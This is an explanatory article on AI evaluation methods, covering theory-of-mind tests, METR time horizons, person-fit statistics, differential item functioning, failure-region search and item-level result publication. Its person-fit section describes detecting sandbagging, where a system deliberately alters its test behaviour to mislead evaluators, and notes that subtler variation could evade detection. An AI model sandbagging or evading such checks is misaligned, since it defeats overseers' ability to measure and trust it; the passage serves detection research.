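| She instead recognises what is inside | 90% |

Guessing between the two foods would give the right answer half the time, so GPT-4's 20% success rate shows that it consistently favoured the food on the label. Explaining transparency made no difference, so misunderstanding the word is probably not the main cause. Stating that the character recognised the contents greatly improved the results, and success rose in 13 of the 14 stories. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often failed to infer that someone who looks into a transparent container will recognise what is there.

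This looks like the third explanation, an ability with a gap in it. But the helpful words also nearly state what the character believes. If the test is meant to show whether a model can work out someone's beliefs from what they see, the added words leave it less to work out. The experiment is strong evidence about which step failed, but people can still disagree about whether that step is part of theory of mind.

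#### Newer models

Current models do much better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations because newer models may have seen the originals in training. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and a Claude model, running the Claude model both with and without reasoning before it answered. Scores depended on the explanation as well as the answer.

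On the ten questions about five of the alterations, Claude with reasoning got full marks, R1 and Grok 3 mini got 90%, GPT-5 got 85%, and Claude without reasoning got 70%. In one question, Jake had put toys in a box and labelled it "nike shoes". Claude without reasoning first said that he would believe the box held shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning mostly helps models reliably use an ability they already had.

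In one of the other two alterations, a character called Lin moves a flower between transparent containers while Adu is away. In the other, Lin moves it from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. The intended answer is that Adu will see the flower as soon as he comes back. Every model scored zero on all four questions, except that GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent containers.

These failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Unlike Ullman's version with the cat on the containers, the stories never say that Adu looks around the room, and they do say that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. A sensible person might therefore answer that he will first look where he left the flower. De Haan and colleagues instead explain the failures by the need for a mental picture of the scene, which people form without effort. On either account, an able test-taker might fail these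 items fairly often, or fail them for lack of something other than theory of mind.

Testing people on the altered stories would help settle this. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* reports that language models and people both did almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief tasks. It also notes that researchers assume such changes don't affect people's performance. That assumption appears in the likelihood calculation as the 10% failure rate for a system with the ability.

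Controls can also reveal shortcuts in models that reason. De Haan and colleagues cite results from Kim and colleagues (2025) on a set of reworded stories. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, answered 99.5% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 28.5% of the questions in which the belief was true. A system that usually assumes the character is wrong would produce this pattern. Because the pattern holds over many items, it is much better evidence of a shortcut than one failed story. With little reasoning, the same model scored 62.5% on false beliefs and 65.5% on true ones, so its average was 64% in both settings. More reasoning affected OpenAI's o1 differently, raising its score on true beliefs from 37% to 49% while its score on false ones stayed above 95%.

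*Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes the success of leading models on these theory-of-mind tests as brittle under simple changes. But it also describes an experiment on two small models in which simple classifiers, trained on the models' internal activity, could identify what a character believed separately from what was true. When the researchers altered the activity the classifiers had picked out, the models' answers changed, even on other kinds of theory-of-mind task. This is evidence that the models keep track of beliefs to some extent, but not that they do so reliably.

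Ullman argues that even if models pass every variation of a test, we may still doubt that they have theory of mind, because people also judge minds by the processes that produce behaviour. He also worries that developers could train on any published list of variations. These concerns are reasonable, but a sceptic who shares them should say what evidence about the process would be convincing.

### Why failures on easy tasks can raise a time horizon

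Failing an easy task can even make a system look more able. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's fitted 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happens because METR also estimates how steep each system's curve is. Under the Rasch model, an extra success always raises the estimate.

The table shows roughly what the two curves predict, working back from their 50% and 80% horizons.

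| Task length | Predicted success, actual results | Predicted success, short failures changed to successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 5.5 hours | 62% | 62% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

A failure on a one-minute task lowers the log-likelihood by about 4 on the flatter curve and 6 on the steeper one, so a few such failures make the flatter curve fit better. But only the curve's position and slope can change, so it can't lower the predictions for short tasks alone. It tilts around the middle, which also raises the predictions for long tasks and moves the 50% point toward longer tasks.

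Results on very long tasks would normally limit this tilt. If the suite had contained many 50-hour tasks and Opus 4.6 had failed nearly all of them, a flat curve would have fit badly. But METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there was little data to pull the curve down at long task lengths. Opus 4.6 was the only system whose 50% horizon fell substantially after the change, probably because it was the closest to the limit of the suite.

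METR tried several remedies, including capping predicted success rates at 99.5% by multiplying each one by 0.995. A failure on an easy task could then lower the log-likelihood by at most 5.3. METR's figures imply that this reduced Opus 4.6's horizon only to about 11 hours. The model probably failed short tasks more often than once in 200 attempts, so the cap could account for only some of those failures.

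The 12-hour figure is therefore partly a result of failures on tasks that take a person a few minutes. It differs from the 9-hour figure because a single curve has to fit both occasional failures on easy tasks and the difficulty of long tasks, so the difference is not evidence that the system got better or worse at long tasks.

### Detecting surprising patterns of failure

Psychometricians have long looked for test-takers whose answers don't fit their estimated ability. Someone who fails easy items and passes hard ones may have copied answers, lost concentration or misread the instructions. A person-fit statistic measures how surprising the whole pattern of answers is.

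The best-known one, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood l, summed over all of a test-taker's answers. The analyst compares it with the value to expect at the estimated ability:

l_z = (l − expected l) / (standard deviation of l).

An l_z near 0 is typical, and a strongly negative one means that the pattern is surprising. The two systems that pass four of the five items both get an estimate of 1.93, but the one that fails the hardest item has an l_z of 0.67, while the one that fails the easiest has an l_z of −2.84. So l_z reflects which item each system failed, information that the Rasch estimate leaves out.

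If l_z followed the standard bell curve, 10% of ordinary test-takers would fall below −1.28. It doesn't quite follow that curve, because the analyst estimates ability from the same answers used to compute l_z. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) covers how to correct for this. Rivera and colleagues avoided the problem by setting their threshold from data. On HarmBench, the lowest 10% of 171 ordinary language models scored below −0.87, so they flagged any system under that value, which sets the false-alarm rate at 10%.

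An experiment examined whether person-fit could detect sandbagging, in which a system deliberately changes its behaviour during a test to make its score misleading. Some systems changed their behaviour only on certain items, and others on all of them.

| Change in behaviour | Test runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Only in one category of items | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Only on items with a particular trigger | 29 of 30 (97%) |
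| On every item | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Selective changes make a system fail items it would be expected to pass and pass items it would be expected to fail, given its estimated ability, so l_z becomes strongly negative. A uniform change mostly produces the normal answer pattern of a system with a different ability. Here the estimated ability usually went up, because the systems became more cautious and HarmBench gives credit for refusing harmful requests. Person-fit detects little after a uniform change because it compares a system's answers only with that system's own ability estimate.

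Evaluators can detect uniform changes by comparing a system's ability with an earlier estimate for the same system. Rivera and colleagues estimated ability again from 40 items and compared it with the earlier estimate. This check flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and together with the first check it caught 94 to 97% of the runs of every kind. An evaluator who tests a system for the first time has no earlier estimate and can use only the first check.

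These detection rates come from about 30 runs each, so the true value of the 90% rate could plausibly be between 75% and 97%. Rivera and colleagues also warn that systems trained to vary their answers more cleverly might be harder to catch.

Even if a check's detection and false-alarm rates are estimated accurately, most of the systems it flags could be ones that aren't sandbagging. Suppose 10 systems in 1,000 sandbag selectively. A check that catches 90% of them will flag 9, but with a 10% false-alarm rate it will also flag 99 of the 990 others. About 8% of the 108 flagged systems would then be sandbagging. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, and the threshold should depend on how many systems the evaluator has time to investigate.

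Unusual patterns of answers can also have ordinary causes. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), a study of language models on medical benchmarks, found surprising patterns far more often in weak models than in strong ones, so a single threshold for all models would flag too many of the weak ones. A model can also look unusual because its abilities develop in a different order from those of the test-takers whose answers set the difficulties. On the Brazilian exam, DeepSeek R1 got many hard questions right and many easy ones wrong. This would probably count as a poor fit on a scale built from people's answers, but it wouldn't suggest deception.

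Person-fit is much less useful for finding a single repeated failure. On a test with 40 items at each of the five difficulties, changing one success at b = −2 to a failure lowers l_z by only about 0.4 for a system with an ability of 1. The system's l_z will therefore look normal even if it fails that item every time, and an evaluator can discover the problem only by examining the item and trying it again.

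## What average accuracy hides and what item-by-item results show

A system that always fails one easy item gets almost the same scores as one that passes it. Failing every item of a certain kind can also barely change a system's scores. A failure region is a describable set of items, such as arithmetic problems with negative numbers, on which a system succeeds far less often than its overall ability predicts.

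Suppose a region makes up a share s of the items, and the system's success rate is r inside the region and q outside it. Its average accuracy, meaning its success rate over all the items, is

s · r + (1 − s) · q.

Very different systems can therefore have the same average.

| Share of items in the class | Success in the class | Success elsewhere | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
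| 5% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 75% | 100% | 95% |

A system can fail every item in a class if the class's share of the test is no larger than the system's overall failure rate. For example, a system that averages 70% could fail every item in a class that makes up 30% of the test. A system that averages 99% must get at least 80% of the items right in any class that makes up 5% of the test, but it could still fail every item in a class that makes up 1%.

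The region may also make up more of someone's work than of the test. If half of a user's problems contain negative numbers and the first system in the table can't solve those, it will solve only half of the user's problems. An average can also rise while accuracy on one class of items falls. Suppose a system passes 90% of items of every kind, and an update lowers its success rate to 50% on a class that makes up 5% of the items but raises it to 94% on the rest. The average rises to 91.8%.

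### Two documented cases

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of systems that looked good on average. One system classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but it was wrong about 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three companies' gender classifiers. They first checked two existing face benchmarks and found that darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of the people in one and 4.4% in the other. A classifier that got the gender of 34.5% of these women wrong and made no other mistakes would score about 98.5% on the second benchmark.

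Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new test from 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test, so the same error rate would lower the average by about 7 percentage points instead of 1.5. The larger group also made its error rate much easier to estimate than in the second of the older benchmarks, where only about 22 of the 500 people were darker-skinned women.

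The other example is an AI system for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. The researchers couldn't easily explain these errors, which the system's average performance concealed. Without knowing what the missed cancers had in common, nobody could say which patients were at risk or collect more cases of the same kind.

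*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* compared 210 cancers missed by AI with 154 missed by people. Masses were the most common type in both groups, at about 41%. Expert readers gave the cancers that AI missed a lower average suspicion score, 25.8% compared with 33.8% for those that people missed. On this evidence, many of the AI's misses were hard cases, and no single type of cancer accounted for them.

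### Groups chosen in advance

The simplest way to look for a failure region is to choose a feature before seeing the results and compare success rates across its values. Buolamwini and Gebru had a reason to choose skin type, since manufacturers calibrate default camera settings for lighter skin. Burnell and colleagues describe a spatial reasoning benchmark whose designers varied the concepts the problems required. Systems did much worse on problems about boundaries than on those about "top" or "bottom".

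A breakdown can reveal a weakness only along a feature that someone recorded. It can also make difficulty look like a special weakness. If a system passes 90% of algebra items and 60% of geometry items, the geometry items may just be harder for every system. A failure region is defined by comparing a system's success with what its ability predicts, so the evaluator needs to know how similarly able systems do on the same items.

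### Differential item functioning

Psychometricians developed a test for this when they worried that exams were unfair to some groups. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of passing it. The question about a regatta, which poor children failed because they didn't know the word, would show DIF if equally able children from richer families usually passed.

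A difference in average success is not enough. Here are invented results on two items for 20 systems from developer A and 20 from developer B. Developer A has more high-ability systems.

| Ability band | Item 1, A | Item 1, B | Item 2, A | Item 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 5 | 6 of 15 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
| High | 12 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 15 | 2 of 5 |
| All | 70% | 50% | 70% | 25% |

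Developer A's systems do better overall on both items. On item 1, the two developers' systems have equal success rates within each ability band, so the overall gap comes entirely from differences in ability. On item 2, B's systems do worse than equally able systems from A.

The Mantel-Haenszel method, a standard test for DIF, combines the bands into one odds ratio:

Σ(A passes · B failures / N) / Σ(A failures · B passes / N),

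where each sum runs over the bands and N is the number of systems in a band. The ratio is 1 for item 1 and 4 for item 2. In the Rasch model, an odds ratio of 4 means that item 2 is about 1.4 units more difficult for B's systems than for A's.

#### Developers compared on a safety benchmark

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied this method to HarmBench, the set of harmful requests that gives credit for refusals. They used published results on 398 items for 81 models, including 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability to refuse, then compared the two developers' models within each band.

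With 398 comparisons, some large differences would arise by chance. The researchers therefore simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference and recorded the largest test statistic in each. They flagged an item only if its statistic in the real results was higher than 95% of these maximums. This limits the chance of any false flags to about 5% if the simulation is realistic.

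The analysis flagged 13 items. It then estimated a separate ability for each of three kinds of request: direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When models were matched on the relevant ability, only one flag remained. This makes sense if two models can reach the same overall score in different ways. A model that is strict about copyright and lax about direct requests may have the same overall score as one with the opposite pattern, but the two will differ on nearly every copyright item.

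The developers' models may still behave differently even though the flags disappeared. Stewart and colleagues point out that the narrower ability estimates use the same items that are being tested, so a real difference between developers on copyright could be counted as a difference in copyright ability. Each band also has fewer than four Anthropic models on average, so only large differences would be detectable.

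They also compared closed models with models that anyone can download. The closed models averaged 78% and the downloadable ones 51%, but no item showed DIF. The closed models refused more often, on roughly the items that their higher ability predicted.

#### The same items in different languages

DIF can also show whether translation changes an item. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 models, each with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on translations of GSM8K's word problems and of MMLU. They fitted a separate Rasch model for each language. To put the languages on one scale, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty rankings changed least across languages as anchors. They then checked whether each remaining item was harder or easier than in English, after allowing for the language's overall difficulty.

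On average, 48.3% of the tested word problems and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items had shifted significantly in difficulty. The average shift for the word problems was 1.14 units, enough to lower a 50% chance of success to 24% if the problem became harder. Swahili and Telugu had the highest share of shifted word problems, at 63% each.

These percentages exclude the anchors, which the researchers chose for their stability, so the share of shifted items in the whole test is smaller. But the shifts were common, and an aggregate check would have missed them. When Dhar and colleagues used difficulties from one language to pick half of the word problems, the models' ranking on that half in another language correlated at about 0.95 with their ranking on the full test. Shifts in opposite directions can largely cancel out in a ranking, but a user who needs a particular kind of problem solved in Swahili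 still gets worse results.

### Automated search for weak slices

Machine learning researchers call any describable subset of the data a slice. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), it is often hard to know in advance which slices matter, and early methods for finding slices where a model performs poorly relied on existing labels. Newer methods create the labels themselves.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, developed one for language models:

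1. A language model writes a short description of the ability that each item requires.
2. Software groups items with similar descriptions, then splits each group into smaller ones, and so on. The result is a tree with the whole benchmark at the top and single items at the bottom.
3. The language model writes a summary of each group.
4. Starting from the top, the software tests whether the system's success rate in a group is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports the group only if every sufficiently large subgroup directly below it also fails the test. Otherwise it looks further down the tree.

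The last rule prevents a misleadingly broad diagnosis. If a system does badly at abstract algebra but well at basic arithmetic operations, the search should report a weakness in abstract algebra, not in algebra as a whole.

On the competition problems in MATH, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, passed 75.1% of the items about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of the items about analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. A single average for MATH would hide this 26-point gap, which shows where the model often fails. However, the trigonometry items may be harder for all models, so these raw success rates don't show that GPT-4o mini is weaker at trigonometry than its overall ability would predict.

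Zeng and colleagues also tested EvalTree on simulated results for an imaginary model with ten planted weaknesses, and it generally identified them better than two earlier methods did. In another experiment, they trained a small Llama model on new problems that targeted weaknesses EvalTree had found. The model's accuracy on MATH improved 2.5 times as much as when they trained it on the same number of general mathematics problems.

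A model's poor result on one slice can also reveal a fault in the evaluation. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. On its slice about ethical and inclusive communication, GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models. Zeng and colleagues found that many of the requests were toxic and that voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused, which largely explains GPT-4's low rank.

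All these methods can find a weakness only if the test includes items that cover it. A test without negative numbers can't reveal that a system fails on them, however carefully someone analyses the results. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated search that writes new questions as it goes and groups the failures into recurring types, and reports that this search found a much broader range of failures than fixed benchmarks did.

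### False regions

An evaluator who looks at enough small slices will find some that seem weak only by chance. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of passing every item, so it has no failure region, and an evaluator divides 1,000 items into 100 slices of ten. The system has a 3.3% chance of passing five or fewer items in any given slice. The evaluator should therefore expect about three such slices, and has a 96% chance of finding at least one. A language model could probably still write a plausible description of what the items in such a slice have in common.

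A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but misses more slices where the system really is weak. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 100 slices below 5%, the evaluator can flag a slice only if its result would occur by chance less than 0.05% of the time. A slice of ten items then counts as weak only if the system passes at most two. If the system's true success rate were 40% in one slice and 80% elsewhere, this test would detect the weakness only 17% of the time. With 50 items per slice and the same standard, it would do so more than 99% of the time.

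Medical studies often have small numbers of cases. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI missed 8 of 95 cancers, and 7 of those 8 were masses. This is only weak evidence that the AI is worse at detecting masses, because 72% of all the cancers in the study were masses. If the AI missed cancers regardless of type, at least 7 of the 8 missed cancers would be masses about 30% of the time.

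Burnell and colleagues recommend using large and varied sets of items, correcting for multiple comparisons, and choosing features in advance where possible. Features can't be chosen in advance for an automated search, because its purpose is to find ones nobody had thought of. EvalTree also runs a separate statistical test on each group without correcting for the number of tests. Users are supposed to allow for this when they choose the threshold.

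The best safeguard is to find a weak slice with one set of items, write down its description, and then measure the system's success on new items that fit the description. If the slice looked weak only by chance, success will return to about 80%, just as Kelley's formula pulls extreme scores towards the mean. A real weakness will remain but usually be a little smaller, because the search tends to pick slices where chance also lowered the score.

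Zeng and colleagues split each benchmark in this way. On the held-out items, success rates in the weak groups were generally below the threshold used to identify those groups. In a stricter test, they looked for weaknesses in MATH and checked them on a different benchmark, CollegeMath. The results still generally matched, which suggests that many of the weaknesses were not specific to one benchmark.

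### Whether an ability estimate reveals a failure region

Item response models correct for difficulty, but a single θ is still an aggregate and can hide a failure region. Suppose a test has 40 items at each of the five difficulties from −2 to 2. A system with an ability of 1 fails every item in a region that contains two items at each difficulty, or 5% of the test. Its Rasch estimate falls from 1 to about 0.79 on average, a drop not much larger than the standard error of 0.18. Its success rate at each difficulty falls by a twentieth of its value, for example from 73% to 69%. A characteristic curve can fit these success rates well without revealing the region.

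The missing information is in the residuals, the differences y − P between each result and the probability that the model predicted. One at a time, most of the ten failures look ordinary. At the estimated ability, the system would fail an item at b = 0 about 31% of the time anyway. But we can add up the residuals over the region and divide by the standard deviation to expect:

z = Σ(y − P) / √(ΣP(1 − P)).

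The model predicts that the system will pass 6.3 of the ten items, with a standard deviation of 1.3, but the system passed none. This gives a z-score of about −5, which is very unlikely to be chance if the evaluator chose the items before seeing the results. The same score is much weaker evidence against chance if a search picked the items because the system failed them.

Residuals can also miss a weakness that every tested system shares. If all the systems fail the same class of items, the item response model estimates that those items are very difficult and predicts the failures correctly, so the residuals are small. The question about the rolling ball, for example, looked difficult on a scale built from models' answers, though adults find it easy. To find shared weaknesses, evaluators need difficulty estimates from another source, such as people's answers or demand ratings. A demand profile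 can still miss a weakness that none of its scales covers.

When some systems fail a class of items and others don't, the residuals for those items tend to be correlated across systems. This suggests that one ability is not enough to explain the results. Stewart and colleagues found strong signs of this in HarmBench, where several factors were larger than random data would produce.

Stewart and colleagues compared how well different statistical models predicted held-back results. The best model with one ability gave the actual result a probability of about 72% (a geometric mean), compared with 77% for a model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests in context and copyright. The abilities for direct requests and requests in context correlated at 0.79 with each other, but at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the ability for copyright. They suggest that copyright differs because reproducing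 a protected text depends mostly on whether an AI model has memorised it.

The two-parameter single-ability model did much worse than the Rasch version, even though it includes the Rasch model as a special case. This suggests that 81 AI models were too few to estimate the two-parameter model well. But separate abilities improved the Rasch version by about the same 5 points, so the gain doesn't depend on the two-parameter model's poor fit. Without the copyright items, a second ability improved the prediction by only about one point. So most of what the single score left out seems to involve copyright.

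Item-level patterns can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined a test of basic deduction in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*. A typical item states that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the items by which models passed them, and items with the same correct answer mostly fell into the same group. One group contained all 240 items whose answer was "sheep", and another contained 326 of the 332 whose answer was "wolf".

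If the items measured only deduction, the name of the animal shouldn't matter. Some models apparently preferred certain animals as answers, perhaps because many stories describe wolves as frightening. A model that favours "wolf" would pass the wolf items without much deduction and its failures would cluster among the others, but its average accuracy would not reveal either pattern.

### Publishing results item by item

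Outsiders can do almost none of this analysis if evaluators publish only averages. Burnell and colleagues propose four guidelines:

1. Break results down by features that could affect performance, and explain any averaging.
2. Design benchmarks to test specific abilities, vary the important features systematically, and label each item with its features.
3. Publish every recorded result for every system on every item, including the steps the system took if there is a record of them.
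4. Publish information about each item, including its correct answer and its labels.

The third guideline takes the least extra work, because the evaluator already has the results. If the items have no labels, other researchers can add their own, as long as they can get the items. But publication was rare when Burnell and colleagues wrote. They cite a finding that only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results. *State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018), the source of that figure, surveyed 400 papers from two conference series. It defined results as the actual outputs of an experiment, such as the category a system chose for each image. The figure is old and describes academic papers, so it is not an estimate of what AI companies do today.

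Burnell and colleagues cite HELM as an example of good practice because its developers at Stanford published results for every item. Such releases have since made much larger studies possible. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, use HELM records covering 172 models and 217,268 questions, and Open LLM Leaderboard records covering 4,416 models and 21,176 questions. The audit of HarmBench also used HELM's published results, so the researchers could find problems with HarmBench's safety score without running any of the 81 models.

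Jiang and colleagues argue that publishing item-level results should become the default. They built OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, in a single format. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252, and 11 are too few to estimate an item's difficulty well. Simple checks can still be useful. On one MMLU item, success rose steadily with the models' scores on the rest of the test. On two others, some stronger models did worse than weaker ones, which may be due to wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording.

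#### What publication costs

The most serious objection to publishing test items is that they leak into training data, after which a test may measure memory instead of ability. Jiang and colleagues reply that a public list also helps developers remove the items from training data and helps outsiders investigate suspicious results. The first benefit depends on developers wanting to remove them. Jiang and colleagues' stronger suggestions are to keep some items secret, give access only to verified researchers, or publish the items after a delay.

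Evaluators can also publish only a table of passes and failures, with a category label for each item but no questions or answers. This would give a developer almost nothing to train on, but researchers could still use it to test for DIF, compute residuals within each category, and check how many abilities the test measures. Methods like EvalTree would need the text of the items to find new categories.

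The same compromise can protect privacy, for example when the items are patients' scans, though small categories might still identify someone. With safety tests, a detailed list of failures could also show people how to get around a model's safeguards. *ProbeLLM* recommends withholding the most dangerous prompts and publishing summaries of the types of failure instead.

Labelling items takes work. For the 1,270 portraits in *Gender Shades*, three annotators labelled skin type and gender, and a dermatologist made the final decisions about skin type. Language models can now label thousands of questions much more cheaply, but evaluators still need to check a sample, because wrong labels can obscure a real region or create a false one. Releasing existing results takes less work because, according to Jiang and colleagues, evaluators only have to convert, check and upload the records, without running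 the models again.

Incentives are also an obstacle. Burnell and colleagues report that many researchers fear others will find flaws in their systems or publish discoveries from their data first. They suggest giving each set of results an identifier that others can cite, and making their publication a condition of research funding. Neither measure would have much effect on a company that doesn't need citations or grants.

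#### What evaluators publish now

In 2026, evaluators still differ in whether they publish item-level results. HELM's safety leaderboard provides a score for each model on each item. Jiang and colleagues found that leaderboards generally don't release item-level results consistently, and that those that do release them use different formats. They write that evaluators routinely discard these records after calculating the averages.

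The large public collections of item-by-item results come mostly from outside evaluators such as Stanford and Hugging Face, not from the companies that build the leading models. Outsiders can therefore look for failure regions on the benchmarks these evaluators run, but not in a company's internal tests unless it releases the results. For a use that no public benchmark covers, the user has to collect a fair sample of that work and test the system on it.
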